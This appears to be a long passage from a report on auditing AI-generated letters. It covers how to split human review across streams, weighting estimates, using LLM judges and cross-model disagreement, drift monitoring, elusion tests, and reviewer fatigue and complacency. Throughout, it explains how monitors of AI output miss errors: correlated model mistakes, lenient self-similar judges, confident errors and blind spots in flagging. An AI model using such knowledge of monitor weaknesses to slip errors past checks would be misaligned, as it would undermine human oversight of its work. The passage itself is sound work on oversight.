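Automatic scores can also be used to estimate S_h, but they can mislead too. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, studied 19 question-answering systems whose answers already had human verdicts. They sorted each system's answers into ten bands by automatic score and compared proportional allocation with allocation based on the uncertainty implied by the scores. The score-based allocation lowered the squared error by 49.5 percent for one system and raised it by 71.7 percent for another. For the second system, almost perfect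 scores in the top band implied that nearly all human verdicts there would be the same, so the band got five checks instead of 25, but people accepted only 77 percent of its answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similar result using a model's own confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions with 80.54 percent accuracy and gave a confidence level for each answer. Choi and colleagues divided the answers into confidence bands and simulated 5,000 audits with 200 human labels each. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each band got the same number of labels (uniform allocation), 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 points with the ideal Neyman allocation.

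A simple random sample of 200 answers, without bands, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Dividing the answers into bands and sampling each band equally was therefore much worse than not dividing them. Most answers fell into a few bands, and equal allocation took too many labels from the nearly empty ones. The audits assumed perfect human labels, and one answer in five was wrong, so the size of the gain may not carry over to rare errors.

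### Allocation for limiting harm

Neyman allocation doesn't account for how much harm an error does. If letters about appeal deadlines and ordinary letters have the same error rate, it gives them the same review rate, even if a wrong deadline does 100 times as much harm as an error in an ordinary letter.

To limit harm, the organisation can apply the cost formula from the previous section to each stream separately:

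f = √(λ × k₂ / (s × N × k₁)).

Here λ is the number of new faults a week in the stream, N is its weekly volume, k₁ is the cost of a check and k₂ is the cost of an error. At the rate the formula gives, the cost of a little more checking equals the damage it would prevent. If the rates together exceed the review budget, the organisation should scale them all down by the same factor. A stream whose errors cost 100 times as much gets ten times the review rate, other things equal. Where the formula gives a rate above 100 percent, reviewers should read everything in that stream.

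Suppose 10,000 of the weekly letters state appeal deadlines and 90,000 are ordinary. Faults are equally frequent per letter in both streams, so nine out of ten occur in ordinary letters, but an error in an appeal letter does 100 times as much harm. The table compares three ways of dividing 1,000 checks, using a catch rate of 60 percent and the average of 1/(f × s) wrong letters per fault. Its unit of harm is one ordinary error.

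| Review rate | Checks: ordinary, appeal | Wrong letters per fault: ordinary, appeal | Average harm per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both streams | 900, 100 | 167, 167 | 1,817 |
| Ten times as high for appeals | 474, 526 | 317, 32 | 602 |
| 100 times as high for appeals | 83, 917 | 1,817, 18 | 1,817 |

The square-root rule cuts the harm by two thirds. Making the checking rate proportional to the harm a fault does works no better than ignoring that harm, because faults in ordinary letters then go undetected for so long that their damage cancels the gain.

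Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* finds the same pattern in airport screening. In its model, officials look for one offender by repeatedly selecting travellers at random, with a higher chance for those they consider more suspicious. Selecting people in proportion to their probability of guilt takes as many screenings on average as giving everyone an equal chance, because officials keep screening the same innocent people. The average is lowest when each person's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of their probability of guilt. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, a traveller nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should be screened three times as often.

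Press also considers an offender whom officials may fail to recognise, and finds that officials should screen more when the chance of recognition is lower. The formula for f likewise raises the review rate as s falls. If reviewers catch errors half as often in one language as in another, the first language should get about 1.4 times the review rate of the second. For errors that reviewers always overlook, the money is better spent on reviewers who know what to look for.

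Scientific American notes that the screening rule needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get. The number of faults per stream of letters is similarly uncertain, although the number of template edits and model updates may give a rough idea. Because the review rate depends on the square root of λ × k₂, errors in estimating that product have less effect. Overestimating it by a factor of four makes the review rate twice as high as it should be and raises the total cost of checks and damage by 25 percent.

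### Recovering the overall rate from unequal review rates

Unequal review rates distort a simple count of errors. Suppose reviewers check 450 of the 90,000 ordinary letters (0.5 percent) and 500 of the 10,000 appeal letters (5 percent). They find one wrong ordinary letter and five wrong appeal letters. Dividing six errors by 950 checks gives an error rate of 0.63 percent, but this gives too much weight to appeal letters, which make up more than half the checks and only a tenth of all letters.

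The remedy is to weight each check by the inverse of its selection probability, a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. An ordinary letter had a 1 in 200 chance of review, so it stands for 200 letters, and an appeal letter stands for 20. The estimated number of wrong letters is

1 × 200 + 5 × 20 = 300,

or 0.30 percent of the batch. Over many repeated samples, this estimate is right on average for the errors that reviewers recognise. If they miss some, the organisation also has to divide each stratum's total by its catch rate. The selection probability belongs in the review record, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

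Large weights make the estimate unstable. The one error found among ordinary letters accounts for 200 of the 300 estimated errors. If the sample had contained no such error, the estimate would have been 0.10 percent, and with two it would have been 0.50 percent. At a review rate of 0.01 percent, a single error would count as 10,000 errors. Letters with no chance of selection can't contribute to the estimate, so even the safest stream needs a minimum review rate.

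The two purposes of allocation therefore conflict. If both streams have a true error rate of 0.1 percent, the unequal checking rates in this example would make the estimate of the overall error rate typically be off by about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.10 points if reviewers spread the same 950 checks evenly.

### Combining human reviews with model ratings

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same weights in a two-stage design. A language model rates every output, and people rate a random subset with known selection probabilities. The estimate is the model's average rating, corrected by the weighted differences between human and model ratings in the subset. Because the organisation sets the selection probabilities, the correction works even if the model's ratings are poor, though the estimate is then less precise.

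The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Suppose an organisation wants the precision of 200 human reviews and R² is 0.7. It needs 65 human reviews if the model rates 2,000 outputs, and 100 are enough if the model rates 400. The number of human reviews can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example, however many outputs the model rates.

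Kim also tested reviewing different strata at different rates. In one example, the model rates 500 outputs in each of two strata, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan uses 94 human reviews, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. A badly chosen split needs 195 to meet the same target. But by Kim's formula, a single rate for both strata would need only about 101, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad split. Across the combinations Kim tried, using different rates saved at most 12.9 percent of the human reviews compared with a single rate.

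An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. Suppose a model judge flags 70 percent of the wrong letters and 1 percent of the correct ones. If one letter in 1,000 is wrong, about 14 of every 15 flagged letters are correct, and R² is 0.045. The two-stage design could save at most 4.5 percent of the human reviews needed to estimate the error rate. Kim also warns that a pilot which overestimates R² leads to too few human reviews. A pilot with only one or two errors could easily overestimate it.

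## Can automated checks show reviewers where to look?

Reviewers have time for 1,000 of the week's 100,000 letters, but a program can give every letter a suspicion score. If wrong letters tend to score higher than correct ones, reviewers will find more errors by starting with the highest scores. The strata in the previous section set a review rate for whole classes of letters, whereas these scores rank individual letters.

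Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates wrong outputs from correct ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all errors, it can be high even when the score fails to detect some of them. A score that ranks 80 percent of the wrong outputs above every correct one, and places the other 20 percent at random, still reaches 0.90.

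### The model's own confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest confidence score is the average log probability of the tokens in the output. An organisation can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, or repeat the request many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Reviewers then start with the letters with the lowest confidence scores.

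Uncertainty scores work best when the model is guessing. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) lists four causes of false statements: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge or reasoning ability, too much randomness, and unfaithfulness to the input. The scores often catch the last three, but a model that has learned something false usually states it confidently. *HACK* (2025) describes another group of errors, in which a model is highly certain of a wrong answer even though it can give the right one when asked differently. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a confident mistake can be as stable as a correct answer, so small changes to the request may not expose such errors either.

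Checks based on the model's confidence are also likely to miss template faults. If a template gives an appeal deadline of 14 days instead of the correct 30, the model copies "14" with near certainty because its confidence reflects how well the number fits the instructions.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked a model each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of runs in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, which made its consistency a better sign that an answer was right. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models make fewer mistakes, so the 48 percent does not indicate current error rates.

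Published tests may also overstate how well error detectors find confident errors. In a survey reported in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), 95.8 percent of authors in the field agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 16.7 percent said they had done so. The paper concludes that most detection methods measure uncertainty the model already expresses.

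### A second model as judge

An organisation can have a second model check each letter against the customer's file and a list of requirements, then send the letters that fail to a reviewer. The second model may catch a wrong name or a sum that doesn't add up, regardless of the first model's confidence. It will probably miss an error in a file that both models rely on, or a factual mistake that both models make.

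*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a method that takes less computation and requires no verdict from the second model. The second model processes the request and the finished answer, and a program records the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. A low average probability marks the answer as suspicious. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

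The results varied widely between pairs of models. In the best case, the first model's uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while the second model's score reached 0.90. For two models with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions, the second model's score was 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. All seven models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

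Judges are also lenient towards models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and measured the 39 models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent. For all nine judges, models whose answers resembled the judge's own got higher marks than their accuracy could explain.

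Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, for 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, which is nine divided by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.39.

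All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong, so a rule that passes unanimous verdicts would have let all 29 through. People disagreed about many of the items, so judges may do better on plain facts such as a deadline.

### Disagreement between models

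A second model can do the same task independently instead of judging the finished letter. A program extracts key facts, such as the deadline and the amount owed, from both versions and sends any mismatch to a reviewer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that its first silently wrong translation came to light when a second model, tried out to save money, disagreed with the first. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that an output should be checked and agreement as weak evidence that it is correct.

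Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

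Models from the same company shared more errors, but buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

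Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much these shared errors matter when one model checks another. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on the same claim, the chance that both accept a false claim is

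p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether judgments based on models' internal activity are more independent of each other than the models' text answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Two models' text answers were both wrong on 13.3 percent of the false claims, and their probes were both wrong on 9.1 percent. This improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were slightly more correlated (0.28) than those of the text answers (0.25).

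Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share accepted by both rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Using a second model from a different family could have a larger effect when errors are rare. In the study, the probes accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, so much of the overlap was due to chance. If both models had the running example's error rate of 0.1 percent, nearly all the overlap would come from the correlation ρ, and lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of errors that the second model repeats from 36 to 26 percent. Whether these correlations hold for rare errors is unknown.

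A plan that sends only disagreements to reviewers would still miss many errors. In the study, disagreement between probes exposed on average 39 to 43 percent of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written. If both models work from the same faulty template or source, they may repeat the error in every affected letter, even if different companies built them.

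A program can expose some of the errors two models share by asking both about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. With a correction for a tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. In most of the remaining cases, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the check found no contradiction.

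*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose a more independent second model. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately. Models whose answers gained less from being compressed together also shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Once they controlled for this measure, differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. Groups of five models chosen using the compression measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

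### Distance, clusters and drift

An organisation can also look for letters that differ from earlier ones. A program called an embedding model turns each letter into a list of numbers, so letters with similar meanings get similar lists. The organisation stores the lists for past letters, measures how far each new letter's list is from the closest stored ones, and sends the most distant letters to reviewers.

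The calculation is easy to do by hand for plain numbers, such as a letter's length. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a score of this kind to find unusual steps in a training run. The score is the distance from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median of all such distances. If letters from one template have a median of 210 words and a median absolute deviation of 8, a letter of 270 words scores 60/11.9, or about 5. Using medians keeps a few extreme letters from distorting the scores.

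Measuring a letter's distance from the organisation's past letters helps find letters in the wrong language, empty paragraphs or text from another customer's case. It does little to help find a letter that gives the deadline as 14 days instead of 30, because the rest of the text is normal. A fault that was already in the past letters also looks normal. Gorbett and colleagues used a related score, based on how unusual two models' internal activity was, to look for false claims that both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.89 on one dataset and 0.50 on another.

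Clustering uses the same lists of numbers to group letters that are close together. Reviewers can read a few letters from each cluster and, when they find an error, then check the letters closest to it. If a bad template produces both correct and wrong letters, all of them may end up in one cluster, so reviewers still have to pick a wrong one and recognise the error.

With enough recorded errors, a program can also search for a property that the wrong letters share, such as a language, a product or a phrase. The filters that Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni built from invalid outputs, described in the first section, automate this search. The search cannot find a group whose errors nobody has recorded, and it easily finds false patterns. Suppose reviewers have recorded ten unrelated errors and the program tries 200 properties, each present in 10 percent of letters. By chance, two or three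 of them will appear in at least four of the ten errors. Reviewers therefore need to test a suspected group on fresh letters.

Drift monitoring compares whole periods instead of individual letters. A program tracks features such as average length, the share of letters that mention a refund, or the share that reject a claim, and raises an alarm when one leaves its usual range. If 20 percent of all letters mention a refund, the weekly count typically varies by chance by about 126 around 20,000, so a fault that drops the refund sentence from 50 letters is hard to detect. But if those 50 letters come from a template that always mentions refunds and normally produces 100 letters a week, the count for that template falls from 100 to 50, which is easy to detect. If the fault changes the refund amount but leaves the sentence in place, neither count changes. Drift monitoring also misses errors that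 were present from the start, because they cause no drift.

### What the flags leave behind

Suppose 50 of the week's 100 wrong letters are scattered and the other 50 come from one bad template. An automated check flags 80 percent of the scattered errors, or 40 letters, and none from the bad template. It also flags 960 correct letters, so reviewers have 1,000 letters to read.

| | Letters | Scattered errors | Errors from the bad template | Error rate |
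|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 4% |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 10 | 50 | 0.06% |

The flagged letters contain 40 errors, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average. But 60 wrong letters remain unflagged, and five out of six of them come from the bad template, compared with half of all wrong letters before the check.

The change also doesn't show up in the review records, because the flagged pile contains 40 errors a week both before and after the template breaks. If the organisation had tested the check on scattered errors, it would still believe that the check catches 80 percent of all errors, when it now catches 40 percent. After ten weeks, the bad template has produced 500 wrong letters, and reviewers have read none of them.

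### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. A program or a keyword search selects the likely ones, and people read only those. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron of how much such searches miss. Lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 percent. Since 79 percent of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they could not tell from the results that so much was missing.

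The elusion test estimates what the search missed by having people read a random sample of the discarded documents. ACEDS, an association of electronic discovery specialists, reports that the test is supplementing or even replacing older validation methods, partly because those methods become burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

For the letters, reviewers can estimate the number of missed errors by drawing a random sample from the unflagged pile and multiplying the share of wrong letters by the size of the pile. Suppose they read 1,000 unflagged letters a week for five weeks and find three errors. That is an error rate of 0.06 percent, or about 59 missed errors a week. If they also find all 40 errors in the flagged pile, the check catches an estimated 40/(40 + 59), or 40 percent. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 19 to 77 percent, but it excludes the assumed 80 percent.

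A single week's test proves much less. Even if reviewers recognise every error, they will find none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged letters 55 percent of the time. By the rule of three, the unflagged pile could then still contain up to 297 errors, in which case the automated check would catch only 12 percent of all errors. To show that at most ten errors remain, reviewers would need to find no errors in a sample of about 24,000 letters.

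ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate how much a review finds, because it leaves out errors that reviewers saw and passed. At a catch rate of 60 percent, reviewers would recognise 24 of the 40 flagged errors. The elusion test would estimate 36 errors in the unflagged pile instead of 60, because reviewers would miss the same share there. The organisation would conclude that it finds 24 out of 60 errors, or 40 percent, when it finds 24 out of 100. Grossman and Cormack calculate the true share by multiplying the rates for the two stages, here 40 percent for the check and 60 percent for the reviewers, which gives 24 percent. ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed.

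The test also has to treat flagged and unflagged letters fairly. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) propose a method for comparing machine-assisted with fully manual review without the validation sample biasing the result. Reviewers may read a letter less carefully if they know a program has passed it, so it is sensible to mix flagged and unflagged letters and hide the flags.

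### How much to keep for a random baseline

A random baseline is the share of reviews that an organisation reserves for letters drawn at random from the whole output, flagged or not. If the check flags only 1 percent of letters, almost all of the baseline comes from unflagged letters, so it can serve as the elusion sample. The baseline also gives every letter a known chance of review, which the weighting described in the previous section requires.

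The table divides 1,000 weekly checks between flagged letters and a baseline, using the same example and a catch rate of 60 percent. The last column applies the earlier formula 1/(f × s) to the bad template, counting only the baseline in f.

| Flagged letters read | Random baseline | Scattered errors caught a week | Wrong letters from the bad template up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 24 | no limit |
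| 800 | 200 | 19 | 833 |
| 500 | 500 | 12 | 333 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 167 |

With a baseline of 200, reviewers keep four fifths of the benefit of the flags, but they take nearly 17 weeks on average to catch a letter from the bad template. A baseline of 500 shortens that to less than seven weeks. The best split depends on how often the check misses faults and how much harm each missed fault does, and the organisation can learn about both only from letters the check did not select.

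Xia and colleagues measured what happens when a targeting signal misses a fault. In their setting, a client pays an outside company to fine-tune, or further train, an existing model, and an auditor can repeat selected training steps to check the company's work. Their program ranked the steps by how unusual their recorded statistics were, assigned 80 percent of the checks to the top 15 percent of steps, and drew the rest at random from all remaining steps. They made real training runs of 200 steps, each with five deliberately faulty steps, and then calculated how many checks would give a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one faulty step.

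When the fault was a learning rate four times too high, three of the five faulty steps were among the 30 most suspicious in every run. Targeted sampling then needed 19 checks, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. A skipped update was usually harder to detect from the statistics. In two of three runs, none of the faulty steps was in the top 30, and targeted sampling needed 92 checks. Thirty of those were spent on the most suspicious steps, so only the other 62 could find a fault. In the third run, one faulty step was in the top 30 and 33 checks were enough.

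The penalty is larger when the budget is small. With only ten checks, targeting gave a 64 percent chance of selecting a faulty step when the fault was the learning rate, compared with 23 percent for uniform sampling. In the two runs where the ranking missed every skipped update, the chance fell to 5 percent because only two of the ten checks were random. The letters are closer to this case because new flagged letters arrive every week and can keep using up the targeted checks.

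The baseline can also improve the flags. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 when the training labels came from the same dataset and 0.64 when they came from other datasets. Letters from the baseline provide labels from the organisation's own output, including errors that the current check misses. But at about one error per 1,000 letters, collecting enough errors to train a better check may take many months.

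## How often do reviewers miss the error in front of them?

In the examples so far, reviewers catch a fixed 60 or 70 percent of errors. In practice, the rate depends on how rare errors are, how long the reviewer has been reading and how reliable the AI has seemed. Psychologists call these influences the low-prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement and automation complacency. All three may affect someone who reads AI-written letters all day when almost all of the letters are correct.

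### Rare errors

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the 2005 experiment that made it widely known. Untrained volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. A tool appeared in 2 percent of about 2,000 images in one part of the experiment, and in half of a few hundred images in the other. The volunteers missed a significantly larger share of the tools when tools were rare, and they raised fewer false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage task rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

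Rarity affects experts too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers. According to Wolfe, the miss rate in normal work was 30 percent, more than double the rate in the session. The cancers were fairly subtle. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening.

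A team's average can hide large differences between people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites a study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In the paper's own experiment, 141 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The share of targets found minus the share of false alarms averaged 0.56 when half the images contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. Students who did well with frequent targets also tended to do well with rare ones (correlation 0.67). A short test with many errors could therefore help an organisation choose reviewers, but it would overstate their catch rate in normal work.

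### Long sessions

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over the course of a session. In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. People watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

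Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

When targets are rare, people can miss more of them the longer they watch. In an experiment in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people missed 40 percent of rare targets in the first block of just under two minutes and 76 percent in the last. With frequent targets, the miss rate fell from 29 to about 17 percent. Each block had only two rare targets, so the figure for any single block is rough.

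The tendency to miss rare targets is distinct from the decline in performance over a long task. Peltier and Becker measured how much each student's performance declined during a separate monitoring task. The correlation between that score and accuracy with rare targets was 0.29, so it explained only about 8 percent of the variation in accuracy. Targets in vigilance experiments also usually vanish after a moment, whereas a letter stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. A tired reviewer can compensate by reading more slowly, or can start to skim.

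### Reliable machines

Automation complacency means that people check a machine less because it has worked well. For example, a reviewer might stop opening the customer's file because last month's letters were all correct. The best-known demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on how people monitor automated systems. Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. A reviewer with this bias might open the file, see a different deadline from the one in the letter, and assume the AI must be right.

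Complacency depends on how the machine has performed, not on how much time has passed, and some evidence suggests that it can return quickly after a failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had programmers complete a series of tasks with an AI coding agent. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, the programmers fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

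An organisation could separate the effects of complacency, fatigue and rarity if it knew which letters were wrong, for example because it had planted the errors. Complacency would make reviewers catch fewer errors in letters they believe come from a reliable system than in the same letters with another label. Fatigue would lower the catch rate late in a session, and a break would restore it. If the rate is low from the first letters of the morning and rises when errors become more common, rarity is the likely cause.

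### Ability to discriminate and willingness to flag

Reviewers can miss errors because wrong letters look much like correct ones to them, or because they want a lot of evidence before they call a letter wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each letter gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, which varies from letter to letter in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average impression is 0 for correct letters and d′ (pronounced "d prime") for wrong ones. The reviewer flags every letter whose impression exceeds a threshold k. Then

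catch rate = Φ(d′ − k) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−k),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The value of d′ measures the ability to discriminate, and k measures how much evidence the reviewer demands. Researchers usually report the threshold as the criterion, c = k − d′/2. It is zero for a neutral reviewer, who is as likely to miss an error as to flag a correct letter.

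The table shows a neutral reviewer and three ways in which the catch rate could fall to 60 percent.

| Reviewer | d′ | k | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.5 | 1.25 | 89% | 10.6% |
| Demands more evidence | 2.5 | 2.25 | 60% | 1.2% |
| Discriminates less well | 1.5 | 1.25 | 60% | 10.6% |
| Neutral, but passes a third of the letters unread | 2.5 | 1.25 | 60% | 7.0% |

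The last three reviewers miss the same share of errors and differ only in their false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on detection rates alone, since they don't reveal this difference. A review team that records only confirmed errors has the same problem, so it should also record mistaken flags.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that discrimination got worse. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop attending for a while. These lapses lower both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, as the last row shows, so they are hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with poorer discrimination. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one recent study that found evidence for all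 three causes and two later ones that confirmed only the stricter threshold and the lapses.

A stricter threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. Among 1,000 letters with one error, the stricter reviewer in the second row raises about 93 fewer false alarms than the neutral one and catches 0.3 fewer errors on average. The stricter threshold is therefore cheaper unless a missed error costs more than about 316 times as much as a false alarm. If we use the department store's costs and assume that a false alarm costs only one more check, a missed error costs 2,000 times as much, so the neutral threshold would be cheaper. Reviewers may adjust to how rare errors are without considering the cost of a miss.

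### The evidence on rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. In each comparison, 1 to 30 percent of the images contained a target in one condition and 40 to 60 percent did in the other.

When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they reported one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations towards "nothing there" (g = −1.80, 95 percent interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Rarity therefore moves people from the first row of the table towards the second. Caruso and colleagues also cite individual experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent, about the difference between those two rows.

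The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn from it to expect nothing. Feedback summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices.

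The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. But the direction is hardly in doubt, as they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift the same way.

### When people widen their definition of an error

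Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. Lyu and others replicated the result, and found that feedback reversed it and produced the usual shift towards missing rare items.

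In visual search, removing feedback has mostly weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. When people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. But the mammography result suggests it can persist with little feedback, since radiologists in a screening service learn the outcome of only some cases.

Reviewers of AI letters rarely hear about the silent errors they missed, but they may hear about their false alarms, because a colleague has to deal with each flagged letter. This could make them less willing to flag letters. In the experiments Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that emphasised misses made people more willing to report a target, so feedback that emphasises false alarms may well have the opposite effect.

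Reviewers are more likely to widen their definition of an error when errors are a matter of degree, such as how misleading a letter is, than when they are clear-cut, such as a wrong deadline. If the seriously misleading letters disappear, reviewers may begin to flag slightly unclear ones, and the reported error rate could stay the same while the letters improve. Written definitions with fixed examples would make this shift in reviewers' standards easier to notice.

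### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on silent errors in AI output. Each of 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect, and in two it failed the checks visibly. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

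The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. They recognised about four more but failed to fix them, so they caught about 45 percent in total. They readily identified the visible failures, but in those cases a comment explained the problem and they couldn't hand in the task until the checks passed.

Fix rates varied widely by defect and by the programmer's skill level. The programmers fixed 75 percent of the defects in a billing task, where the agent ignored refunds, but only 8 percent in a scheduling task, where the agent merged classes that were merely back to back. Beginners fixed 17 percent of all silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 percent.

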